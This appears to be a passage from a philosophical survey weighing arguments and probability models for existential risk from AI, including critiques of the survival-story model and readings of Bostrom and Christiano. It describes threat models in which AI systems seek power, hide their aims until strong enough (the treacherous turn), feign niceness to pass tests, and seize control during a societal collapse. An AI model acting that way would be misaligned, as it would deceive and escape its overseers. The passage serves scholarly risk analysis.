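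Multiplying the probabilities that each story fails turns moderate disagreements about the stories into enormous ones about doom. The strong optimist considers each story nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, and the pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of survival, but those chances are 99.99% and about 34%. They also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance of succeeding, and put that person's probability of doom between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

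Neither slip affects their main conclusion, that the probability of doom is significant, say at least 5%. They reach it by arguing that the strong optimist's numbers are too high, given the challenges to each story. But all the numbers in the table are illustrations, and the method gives no way to tell which column is closest to the truth. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that work on catastrophic AI risk usually handles uncertainty through narrative and multiple scenarios rather than explicit probabilities. The four-layer model makes the probabilities explicit, so two readers can at least see which ones they disagree about.

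### Why each estimate assumes the earlier failures

Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of failing. If the two failures are independent, both will happen 25% of the time. But both might depend on whether researchers understand what goes on inside AI systems, so that they always happen together, which would be 50% of the time. If they never happen together, the chance of both is zero. The separate chances therefore aren't enough to work out the chance that both fail. We also need the chance that oversight fails if alignment has failed, which is 50%, 100% and 0% in the three cases.

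Cappelen and colleagues imagine someone stranded on an island that boats from two companies might reach. To estimate the chance of rescue, the castaway should ask how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't. If a storm has kept the first boat in port, it has probably kept the second there too.

They call the challenges to their four stories structurally independent but acknowledge some overlap. For instance, AI systems in strategic conflict with people would be harder both to align and to oversee. This is a reason to think oversight less likely to succeed once alignment has failed.

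Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, tries to show how much this could matter. People may well use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, which works only if the monitors are aligned. If such methods account for half of the 50% chance of successful oversight, that chance falls to 25% once alignment has failed. The moderate optimist's estimate then rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi gets 10.4% by treating a ban on research as a third way to achieve oversight, which is also unavailable by that stage.

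These figures depend on how many methods one lists and on treating them all as equally likely, which Grossi admits is controversial. They also don't show that the formula is wrong, since Cappelen and colleagues stipulate that the moderate optimist's 50% for oversight is conditional on alignment having failed. But a reader could think about oversight in general, settle on 50% and mistakenly enter that number.

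An attempt to make one layer work can also damage a later one. Grossi imagines a frightening accident that leads to a push for a ban, so funding for AI research dries up. A powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people's methods for controlling it are out of date. "The ban fails" therefore covers both futures in which nobody tried to ban the research and futures in which trying left people worse prepared, and any estimate of how likely oversight is to work has to average over the two.

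### Who has to prove what

Cappelen and colleagues claim that their approach shifts the burden of proof. Sceptics usually criticise stories of destruction as speculative. Once the question is how humanity will survive, they have to defend their own story, which may be just as speculative. Vredenburgh welcomes this shift. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, concludes more even-handedly that neither side can treat its own view as the default.

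Dung's reading seems right. A sceptic doesn't have to say which story will come true, just as someone with four job applications can expect an offer without knowing who will make it. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that anyone who gives survival through a plateau at most an 80% chance must give survival through alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to keep the probability of doom below 5%. They describe these as quite strong attitudes. But a 55% chance for each of two plateaus gives about an 80% chance of at least one, and 50% each for alignment and oversight gives 75%. So a reader who considers every story roughly as likely as not puts the probability of doom close to 5%.

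The more confident someone is, on either side, the more they have to prove. If all four survival stories have the same conditional chance of success, a 1% probability of doom requires a chance of about 68% for each, and the strong optimist's one in ten thousand requires 90%. A proponent who puts doom at 90% has to give each story less than 3%, which also needs a great deal of support. Cappelen and colleagues have a good reply to someone who dismisses the risk, but under their model someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe has just as much to prove.

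Sorting arguments this way also doesn't settle what to do about a given probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when philosophers dismiss AI risk, it is often unclear whether they consider the risk negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't. The survival stories challenge only the first position. Someone who holds the second could accept the moderate optimist's 6.25% and still think people should ignore the risk.

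### Survival among many AI systems

Dung's main objection is that the list of stories is incomplete. Suppose many superhuman AI systems exist, most or all of them misaligned, and none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity might survive in such a "multipolar" world even without a plateau, alignment or human oversight. Dung suggests that humans haven't wiped each other out for a similar reason. No single person has been able to destroy everyone else, and large groups that wanted to would find it hard to coordinate.

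Cappelen and colleagues had mentioned this possibility as a limiting case of oversight. But they define oversight as people detecting and disabling dangerous systems, and in Dung's example people do neither. Stretching the definition to cover it wouldn't help much, because anyone who didn't think about this possibility when estimating the chance of survival will have put that chance too low.

According to Dung, the calculation therefore gives only an upper bound on the probability of doom. An ordinary argument for doom, such as one from misalignment, gives only a lower bound because it covers just one route to catastrophe. He recommends using both kinds of estimate. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of them must be wrong.

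Cappelen and colleagues suggest solving the problem with a fifth category for "other survival stories", but Dung replies that nobody can estimate the probability of a category without some idea of what is in it. Grossi shows how arbitrary the result could be. Giving the new category a 50% chance halves the moderate optimist's figure to about 3.1%. If the category contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the figure falls to 0.39%.

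In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept multipolar survival as a fifth story and agree that, in principle, their method gives an upper bound, but they deny that this bound is far too high. They argue that if you list the obvious reasons why a friend might miss your party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, you may overlook something, but your estimate of the chance that the friend will come will still be fairly reliable.

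The party analogy assumes too much, because people have been to many parties and know why guests don't come, whereas nobody has experience of surviving superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues had also just added a reason to their list at a critic's suggestion. They connect this reason with scalable oversight, research on how weaker AI systems can help to control stronger ones. Scalable oversight covers the case in which aligned systems restrain misaligned ones, but not the case in which all the systems are misaligned and block each other.

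A multipolar world may not be safer, either. Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model in which any given superintelligence has some chance of being aligned. If that chance is 30% and there is only one superintelligence, humanity has a 30% chance of survival. With many, about 30% would be aligned, and if the systems bargained, the aligned ones might secure a similar share of the world's resources, enough for humanity to survive. Cappelen and colleagues then list reasons to doubt the model: the systems might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity despite the others, and the aligned ones might be less capable.

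### A plateau that isn't safe

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, has the opposite worry, that the model counts some dangerous futures as safe. In the model, a technical plateau that prevents anyone from building extremely powerful AI is enough for safety, so the remaining layers are unnecessary. Vredenburgh thinks this assumes that the risk is decisive in Kasirzadeh's sense. If the risk is accumulative, ordinary AI systems could cause the collapse even decades after AI progress had stopped.

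Accidents might not prompt a ban in time, either. Before a financial crisis, a bank that runs short of cash can borrow from other banks, so small failures cause little alarm while the whole system becomes more fragile. If AI weakens institutions in the same way, governments might not see an accident large enough to frighten them until those institutions collapse.

Vredenburgh also objects that the definition of survival leaves out a future in which people live on with very low wellbeing, perhaps because AI systems have taken most of the resources. Cappelen and colleagues concede the omission but suspect that it would make little difference to the estimate, because AI systems that competed with people for resources would have no obvious reason to stop at leaving them in poverty. They add that deciding what counts as an existential risk is partly conceptual engineering, which means choosing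 or revising concepts to suit a purpose. Similarly, they offer the four stories as a useful way to divide up the future, not as the only correct one.

Their first reply on accumulative risk is that Vredenburgh's two distinctions cut across each other. A sudden nuclear war could leave survivors at the edge of subsistence, so a decisive event can lead to low wellbeing. AI systems could also accumulate power slowly and only then kill everyone, so a slow process can lead to extinction. They are right about this, but it doesn't answer the objection about plateaus. The second example also involves systems that can defeat humanity, whereas Vredenburgh is worried about systems that can't.

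Their second, more relevant reply is that if relatively weak AI systems caused human extinction over several hundred years, this would not count as a technical plateau, because the systems were evidently powerful enough to cause extinction. That follows from their definition, but it also changes the first premise, because "extremely powerful" no longer has to mean much more capable than today's systems. Existing AI, used widely enough for long enough, may already qualify. If so, neither scientific barriers to further progress nor a ban that left existing systems in use would make the first premise false. Readers who gave the plateaus a high probability because they expect progress to stall would then have to lower it.

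If readers instead keep the ordinary meaning of "extremely powerful", they need to add the risk that remains after a plateau. The strong optimist expects a plateau of one kind or the other with 99% probability. If weaker AI still had a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in that case, this would add almost two percentage points to the optimist's 0.01%, making the total about 200 times larger. Dung's upper bound therefore holds only for destruction by extremely powerful AI. As an estimate of all existential risk from AI, the calculated figure is pushed too high by missing survival stories and too low by ignoring catastrophes that happen despite a plateau, so without further information it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

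### Arguments with other premises

Plateau and non-plateau stories together cover every way this argument could be unsound, even if the list of four is incomplete. But the conclusion could still be true even if the argument is unsound.

Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a race to develop AI that leads to nuclear war between the United States and China before either has built anything extremely powerful. The first premise of their argument would then be false, but humanity might still be destroyed. They say they aimed to think through the ways humanity survives AI, not to classify every way it might fail to survive.

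The method extends to other arguments, because the premises of any argument can be negated. Cappelen and colleagues note that every premise of Dung's 2024 argument for human disempowerment becomes a survival story when negated. Negating the premises of the argument from preventive war gives three survival stories. Either no state comes to believe that a rival is about to gain decisive power through AI, or no state starts a war over it, or enough people survive the war to recover. None of these three requires AI progress to stop or AI systems to have harmless goals.

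One false premise is enough to defeat an argument that AI will destroy humanity. But humanity survives only if every such argument has a false premise, and the same failure may not defeat them all. If the only danger came from AI systems' own goals, reliable alignment would make the second premise of the two-premise argument false. Alignment would not stop a government from attacking a rival whose AI it feared.

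## Which premises each family needs, and which families stand alone

The table shows which of seven premises each of six kinds of argument needs. "Yes" means the argument fails without the premise, and "no" means the argument doesn't use it. Other entries mark cells that people could reasonably fill in differently. "Strong instrumental convergence" stands for Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would probably seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

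| | Superhuman capability | Rapid self-improvement | AI goals | Misalignment | Strong instrumental convergence | Deployment despite danger | Unrecoverable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking with a singularity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Building may be enough | Yes |
| Power-seeking without one | In some tasks, or through numbers | No | Yes | Usually | Disputed | Usually | Yes |
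| Accumulative collapse | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Human level may be enough | No | Perhaps | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse | Disputed | No | No | No | No | Access is enough | Yes |
| Race or war | No | No | No | No | No | Not always | Yes |

The only premise that all six need is that the outcome would be unrecoverable, which is part of what "existential catastrophe" means. A critic therefore can't defeat them all with one objection about AI systems' capabilities or goals. The argument from war needs hardly any of the other premises in the table. The table has no columns for its premises about what governments believe and do, because the other families don't share them.

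Sienicki and Sienicki discuss properties that could make an autonomous AI system dangerous, but warn against treating them as a universal checklist, which is a reason to go through the families one at a time. People can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, and failures that arise from competition may depend more on deployment decisions.

### The contested cells

Whether misuse arguments must assume superhuman capability depends on how the catastrophe would happen. Suppose AI gives thousands of novices the skills of today's best virologists. Attacks would probably become more common, but if none of today's virologists could end humanity, none of the novices could either. Extinction would then be possible only if many attacks at once could do what one couldn't. An argument that misuse could cause extinction may therefore need to assume AI that surpasses every human expert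 in at least one dangerous field. Arguments about permanent tyranny may not need this assumption, because a ruler could replace soldiers and censors with systems no more capable than the people they replace.

The gradual disempowerment argument needs AI only to be cheaper than people, even if it is no better. A system that does accounts as well as an accountant, for a hundredth of the cost, would meet that condition in accounting.

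Both arguments from power-seeking depend on AI systems pursuing goals. One reason to expect such systems is that they would be useful. Bales and colleagues also describe coherence arguments, according to which an agent can be exploited unless it maximises expected utility, that is, acts as though it gave every outcome a value and chose the best average result. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with their original drink. If advanced AI systems can't be exploited in this way, the argument goes, they will maximise expected utility and so will have goals. Critics reply that the connection between avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility is less straightforward.

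Accumulative collapse doesn't depend on this dispute. Kasirzadeh observes that discussions of decisive risk have historically centred on agents, while work on social risks also covers other kinds of AI. It is less clear whether gradual disempowerment depends on it. AI systems that replace managers and officials would take over planning, so they may need goals, but these can be the goals their owners chose. The argument could therefore require AI systems to have goals but not to be misaligned.

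Arguments from power-seeking usually need misalignment and strong instrumental convergence as premises, but they need neither if someone gives a system a power-seeking goal on purpose. If there is no singularity, the need for strong instrumental convergence is also disputed, because many systems with modest goals might together disempower people. That objection doesn't apply if a single system ends up making the decisions for the whole world, since the outcome then depends on that system's goals.

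The premise that people will deploy dangerous AI systems is a substantial one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith points out that if nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying, not to keep dying in crashes. Similarly, if house-cleaning robots kept killing cats, companies would struggle to sell them. He worries more about systems that do well enough in tests to tempt people to deploy them than about systems that misbehave openly. In an experiment he cites, a researcher tested digital organisms in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test, so they survived and could replicate outside it.

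An intelligence explosion might lead to catastrophe without anyone releasing the system, because it could break out of a laboratory. Misuse requires only access to a model, and a thief could steal one that its developer had kept private. A government could attack a rival to stop it from finishing its AI, before anyone had deployed it, but a war that starts because AI has made submarines easier to find requires someone to have deployed that AI.

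The arguments from accumulative collapse and gradual disempowerment need the premise that people will keep deploying AI across society while the harm builds up. Competition is the usual explanation, but competition doesn't always have this effect. Carlsmith mentions the drug industry, where being first is valuable but companies haven't raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and market forces.

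The last column is the same in every row, but the evidence needed to support it differs. For gradual disempowerment, Sienicki and Sienicki say the argument has to show more than that people delegate decisions to AI. It also has to show that they would lose every realistic way to reverse this, whether through the right to overrule the systems, other ways to get the work done, or institutions that could change the arrangement.

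### One family or two

Bales and colleagues treat power-seeking and the singularity as two arguments, and Thorstad calls them the two leading arguments for existential risk from AI. Chalmers's singularity argument is not a separate family, however, because it concludes only that there will be AI far beyond human level. It supplies a premise about capability to the power-seeking argument and relies on that argument to conclude that such AI could be catastrophic.

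Bales and colleagues identify two ways an intelligence explosion could be linked to power-seeking. The explosion could cause dangerous power-seeking if people trying to improve AI set it off and it produces misaligned systems with very great abilities. It could also result from power-seeking if a misaligned system starts it by improving itself.

If power-seeking comes first, the argument needs a misaligned system that is good enough at AI research to improve itself but may not yet be able to overpower people. Carlsmith notes that weaker systems are easier to correct, so people might have a chance to intervene that they wouldn't have if the first misaligned system were already superintelligent. This version also faces Salib's objection that a system might not improve itself because its successor could have different goals.

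An intelligence explosion could also lead to catastrophe without any AI system seeking power for itself. For example, it could produce a perfectly obedient superintelligence that its owner used to rule the world forever. An argument based on this scenario would be an argument from misuse with rapid self-improvement as an extra premise. Fear of an explosion might lead a state to attack a rival's laboratories, even if an explosion were impossible.

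Power-seeking is therefore better treated as one family with two versions, and the singularity as a possible source of capability for several families. Rapid self-improvement is still essential to the version that Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which one project gets far enough ahead to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Bostrom thinks superintelligence would most likely emerge either within days or over months or years.

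### Power without an explosion

Bales and colleagues describe three ways for AI systems to gain power, none of which requires an intelligence explosion. One is supercapability, or very high ability at tasks useful for gaining power. A supercapable system needn't have a unified general intelligence or be conscious. It could arise through an explosion or steady progress.

People often run several ideas together when they talk about "take-off", the transition to much more capable AI. Carlsmith separates five:

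- Progress is fast.
- Progress is faster than past trends would have predicted.
- One group ends up far ahead of everyone else.
- AI speeds up AI research so much that growth becomes explosive.
- A single system repeatedly improves itself.

He thinks there could be serious risk without any of these. Some of them could also occur without the others. For instance, better software could bring fast progress without AI speeding up AI research, if there was already plenty of computing power to run it.

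There is also no obvious reason for slow progress to stop at the human level. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and Carlsmith, citing Bostrom, says modern processors run about ten million times faster. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power it would take to train a system at a given level of ability, and then when developers are likely to use that much. They can do this with or without assuming that AI speeds up its own development.

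Supernumerosity is the existence of so many copies of capable AI systems that their numbers alone could give them collective power. Software is easy to copy, so the population could grow quickly even if no system was more capable than a person. However, the copies would have to cooperate. That might be easy if they all had the same goal for the world, such as more paperclips, but not if each aimed to be the one that survived. Carlsmith says the safety of different AI systems may be correlated even if their developers don't coordinate. A shared fault could make many systems dangerous at once, but it wouldn't necessarily make them work together.

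People might also hand over power voluntarily, because AI systems can do useful work with it. Carlsmith imagines scientists creating chimpanzees much cleverer than people and rewarding them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimps don't care about being helpful, but they can design vaccines and win elections for whoever uses them. People who refuse to use them lose to people who do, so the chimps keep gaining influence until some of them have the opportunity to seize power.

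Handover may require the least ability from AI systems, but arguments about it can belong to either power-seeking or gradual disempowerment. If the systems use the power people gave them to take more, the argument belongs with power-seeking. It belongs with gradual disempowerment if they only keep doing their jobs until nobody can take those jobs back, because no system has sought power.

### If there is no singularity

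*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the intelligence explosion the "foundational premise" of the case for existential risk, and objects that no AI architecture has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since described AI doing much of the coding in their research, but people are still involved. If there is never an intelligence explosion, only the argument in the first row of the table fails, because the other five don't need rapid self-improvement.

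The loss of that row does reduce the risk. As an illustration, suppose an explosion has a 20% chance of happening, and AI systems have a 30% chance of permanently taking over if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The total risk of a takeover is

$$0.2\times 0.3+0.8\times 0.05=0.10.$$

Someone who then rules out an explosion should lower this from 10% to 5%. Futures without an explosion contributed 4 percentage points of the risk when they were 80% likely, so they contribute 5 now that they are certain.

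Thorstad says that people who argue for existential risk without relying on a singularity must work harder to show that AI could form a singleton, that it could cause an existential catastrophe, and that the problem is urgent. Only arguments that end with a single ruler need the singleton, and Carlsmith's isn't one of them.

Safety research may be less urgent because work on today's systems may be useless for distant ones, just as methods for logic-based expert systems would be of little use for deep learning. Later generations may also know more and have more money to spend. These are reasons to postpone the work, but they don't show that a catastrophe is unlikely. They also apply only if the danger is distant, and it may not be, because AI can progress quickly without an intelligence explosion.

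Denying the singularity also makes the argument from gradual disempowerment somewhat less urgent. Thorstad notes that on leading economic theories, rapid AI-driven technological growth would cause runaway economic growth, and workers might no longer be able to earn even subsistence wages. Some authors have proposed windfall clauses, which would require technology companies to share profits above a certain level. Thorstad thinks slower progress would make these proposals less urgent but still important. Governments would have more time to respond, but people could still lose their influence permanently if governments didn't use that time.

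An earlier criticism, *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), finds that the barriers to an intelligence explosion through better algorithms are prohibitively high. It expects many AI systems to compete for cognitive resources, with no single system in control, and advises people who worry about the ethics of AI's future to turn their attention elsewhere. But a world of many competing systems could still be dangerous. The arguments from supernumerosity and gradual disempowerment both assume many AI systems, and the arguments from misuse and war don't depend on how many there are.

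### If few agents would pursue that much power

If Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false and very few kinds of agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity, both versions of the power-seeking argument lose their usual support. People could still start an intelligence explosion, but there would be no general reason to expect the resulting superintelligence to take over. The arguments could still work if somebody chose a dangerous goal on purpose, if many systems each sought less power but together gained enough to disempower humanity, or if training was likely to produce one of the few kinds of agent that do seek that much power.

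The other four families would survive, because none of them relies on AI systems seeking power. Gradual disempowerment might even become more plausible. If years of experience showed that AI systems did not seek power, companies and governments would have less reason to keep people in charge of important decisions, and disempowerment could happen faster.

Thorstad argues that because both leading arguments face challenges, policy interest in existential risk from AI, such as Britain's 2023 summit and a Californian bill, urgently needs justification. He adds that doubts about this risk could strengthen the case for spending on poverty and global health instead. These points are fair to the extent that concern about the risk rests on those two arguments. But a government could reject both and still fear that AI will help someone create a pandemic, so Thorstad would need separate objections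 to the other families to support his conclusion about the overall risk.

One such objection is that humanity would recover from any disaster that left enough survivors. Anyone who accepts this can reject accumulative collapse, along with the versions of misuse and war that leave enough survivors. The main arguments left would be gradual disempowerment and a tyranny that AI makes permanent. In both, society keeps working but people can't change how it is run, so the objection does little to answer them. A reader who rejects the singularity, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and unrecoverable collapse could therefore still consider AI an existential risk, but for reasons that have little to do with superintelligent machines turning against people.

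### Adding the families together

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports a complaint that people often misread arguments about catastrophic AI risk as a single story in which every step has to happen. It cites Barrett and Baum (2016) and Sotala (2018) for alternatives that separate the possible paths, including fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In such a tree, "and" joins premises that must all hold, like Carlsmith's six, while "or" joins the separate families, because any one route is enough for a catastrophe.

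Adding a family can therefore raise the total risk, but by how much depends on what the families share. All the figures here are illustrations. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one family's premises are all true and a 3% chance for another. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

$$1-0.95\times 0.97=7.85\%.$$

Now suppose that both families need the same premise, which has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, they succeed independently with chances of 50% and 30%. Taken separately, they still come to 5% and 3%, but together they give

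$$0.10\times(1-0.5\times 0.7)=6.5\%.$$

The total is lower because the two families now succeed together more often, and the total counts those overlapping cases only once. The difference grows as more families depend on the same premise. Six independent families at 5% each would give a total of about 26.5%. If all six needed the 10% premise, and each had an independent 50% chance of succeeding if that premise held, the total would be about 9.8%. Adding more families could never raise it above 10%.

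A shared premise also changes how much refuting one family weakens another. If the two families are independent, learning that the first fails leaves the second's probability at 3%. If they share a premise, the second falls to about 1.6%, because the first may have failed due to that premise being false. If the shared premise were shown to be true, the second would rise to 30%.

The catastrophe in one family can prevent the catastrophe in another. A nuclear war that destroyed the world's chip factories might stop AI from displacing people, and a takeover within a year would leave no time for decades of gradual disempowerment. If two families describe catastrophes that can't both happen, you add their probabilities, which gives 8% in the example. Other families overlap. Kasirzadeh's MISTER story includes regional conflicts that become larger wars and criminals who attack power grids, so someone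 who estimates accumulative collapse, misuse and war separately may count the same future three times. If every future in the 3% family were also in the 5% family, the total would be only 5%.

Families can still be linked even if they have no premise in common. Power-seeking and preventive war share almost no premises in the table, but an intense race to build AI would make both more likely, because developers would have less time for safety and governments would have more reason to fear their rivals. An agreement that slowed the race could reduce both risks without refuting either argument.

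## Whether the schemes fit what proponents have written

Few proponents list their premises. Most write popular books, essays and blog posts that mix arguments with stories and advice, so philosophers have to work out the premises themselves. Readers can check the result by answering the same five questions about each text: how capable the AI has to be, whether it must improve itself rapidly, what the author assumes about its goals, how fast the catastrophe comes and what makes it permanent.

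Three books and a blog post give quite different accounts of the risk. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the oldest. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell blames the way researchers give machines their objectives. The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two scenarios in his blog post *What failure looks like* (2019). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title summarises its conclusion about superintelligence.

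| | How capable must the AI be? | Must it improve itself rapidly? | What are its goals? | How fast is the catastrophe? | Why is it permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Far ahead of people and of every rival | In the main scenario | Almost any goal that nobody chose with great care | Sudden, perhaps after a long pretence | One AI controls the world |
| *Human Compatible* | Better than people at making decisions | No | A fixed objective that people specified badly | Left open | The machine stops people from switching it off |
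| *What failure looks like*, first scenario | Better than people at steering society by trial and error | No | Things that are easy to measure | Gradual | People can no longer understand or correct the system |
| *What failure looks like*, second scenario | Able to outwit attempts to detect it | No | Influence, in some systems | Usually a slow build-up and a sudden end | The systems that seek influence survive |
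| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Superintelligent | No | Strange preferences that nobody chose | Left open until the end | Everyone is dead |

### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In Bostrom's main scenario, one project's AI gets so far ahead that it has what he calls a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on his book, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. How large an advantage is sufficient depends on the competition. Pivocajs, Leo and Pablo (2020) note in a wiki entry on the term that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

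Decisive risk in Kasirzadeh's scheme is the possibility of an abrupt event, whereas a decisive advantage is a position that someone could hold for years without using it. One member of Grace's reading group suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs while building more. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. If the first member was right, the United States had a decisive advantage and no catastrophe followed. An AI system might also gain such an advantage slowly, over decades.

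The holder of a decisive advantage doesn't have to be a misaligned AI. A government with a perfectly obedient AI could have one, and any catastrophe would then come from misuse. The argument from preventive war begins with a state's fear that a rival is about to get one. Several families of argument therefore use the concept as a premise about capability. Not every AI catastrophe requires a decisive advantage, since an AI system could launch an attack that destroyed civilisation along with the computers it ran on, without ever dominating anything.

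The claim that one project could get so far ahead needs a further argument. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, which goes through the book premise by premise, Bostrom relies mainly on a very rapid takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, lists his three speeds for the transition from human level to superintelligence: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (possibly only minutes).

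Speed matters because it turns a lead in time into a lead in ability. Suppose that every project's research output doubles once every $d$ months and the leader is $L$ months ahead. Then the leader's output is

$$2^{L/d}$$

times that of its nearest rival. With a six-month lead, this is twice as much if output doubles every six months, but 64 times as much if it doubles every month. Grace's discussion mentions a 10,000-fold gain in productivity as roughly what a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to outcompete the rest of the world. With a six-month lead, a gap that large requires a doubling about every two weeks. With a five-year lead, a doubling every four and a half months is enough. A slower takeoff can therefore produce a decisive advantage if the leader stays ahead for long enough, a possibility that Daniel Kokotajlo defended in a 2019 post listed by Pivocajs and colleagues.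 The calculation assumes that rivals can't copy or steal the leader's work, which is a generous assumption over five years.

One member of the 2014 discussion thought a project would need much less than a 10,000-fold gain, because it needn't match the whole economy if it can overpower the right part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano was sceptical. He replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave such a project with a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions.

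The member who had suggested the atomic bomb example also cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, each by a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spanish had help from European diseases and local rebels. Kokotajlo answered years later that an AI could have local help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's strategic advice. If so, people living through it might well think the danger came from the war, and find out only afterwards that they had lost control to an AI.

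The speed of the takeoff and the speed of the catastrophe can also differ in Bostrom's own argument. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to please its sponsor and discovers that the best way to do so is to turn the sponsor into "a grinning idiot". Nobody can stop it if it already has a decisive advantage, but otherwise it may hide the idea until it is strong enough. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops hiding it a treacherous turn. His scenario therefore requires the AI to have an overwhelming advantage when it acts, but it may have wanted to act long before then.

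### Christiano's two scenarios

Christiano starts by rejecting what he calls the stereotype, in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He calls his first alternative "going out with a whimper".

Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure over short periods. If someone wants Bob to vote for Alice, they can try many ways of persuading him and see which work. Helping Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants is much harder, because trial and error can't show which answer is right. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap. He predicts that police forces will get better at lowering the number of reported crimes, which they can do by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. Companies will increase their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors will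 own shares in these companies, but their advisers will manipulate them into thinking they are having an effect on the world.

For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning, so correcting it also requires trial and error by machines, which pursue some measurable objective of their own. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a time, so it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong.

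Christiano's first scenario closely resembles gradual disempowerment, since it is slow, involves many AI systems and has no collapse. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument could work even if every AI system did what its owner asked, whereas Christiano describes what he expects if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. An adviser that was trying to help an investor wouldn't manipulate them. Solving intent alignment might therefore prevent much of Christiano's first scenario without preventing the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A scheme based on outcomes would put the two texts together, while a scheme based on essential premises would separate them.

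It is also debatable whether the first scenario is an existential catastrophe. Christiano imagines humanity spreading through the stars with its current values reduced to one force among many, and not a strong one. Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, says that Christiano and Grace, who argues along similar lines, don't seem to take a position on whether such harms are existential catastrophes. They probably would be under Ord's definition if people had permanently lost the ability to direct their own future. The loss could be permanent even if no machine tried to stop people from reversing it. A post for Oxford University Press about Bostrom's book illustrates this with the question of where the off-switch is for the entire internet.

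The second scenario, "going out with a bang", begins with AI training, which searches through huge numbers of ways of thinking and keeps whatever performs well. A system that wanted influence would perform well, because good performance is a way to get influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training will produce such systems. Influence-seeking may be more common than the intended goal, because a wide variety of goals could lead to it. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough for seeking influence to improve its score. Christiano considers it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a real effort to prevent it.

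Once such systems exist, testing may not remove them. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice is the best way to gain influence. Most of these systems make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Meanwhile, society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once.

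At that point, the systems' incentives change. A system that misbehaves on its own is likely to lose its position, but one that misbehaves while everything else is failing may keep what it seizes. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response, which makes the shock worse and causes others to fail. The systems don't need to agree on a plan, because they all respond to the same opportunity.

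The second scenario fits two families. It belongs to power-seeking because misaligned systems seek influence and together disempower humanity, much as in Carlsmith's premises. It also matches Kasirzadeh's description of accumulative risk almost word for word, since society grows fragile, an event triggers a collapse and nobody can recover. Unlike the MISTER story, it includes a reason the collapse might be permanent. Christiano says the main difference from an ordinary accident or conflict is that sophisticated influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably can't get rid of them.

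The boundary between the two scenarios isn't sharp either. Christiano sees no clean line between a system whose measurable goal has stopped tracking what people want and a system that isn't pursuing that goal at all. He also describes a version of the second scenario with no collapse, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. It may then be impossible to say whether the army had been seeking power or only following a badly chosen measure of success. Sorting by premise depends on that difference, so some possible futures have no definite place in the scheme.

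### Two books about misaligned machines

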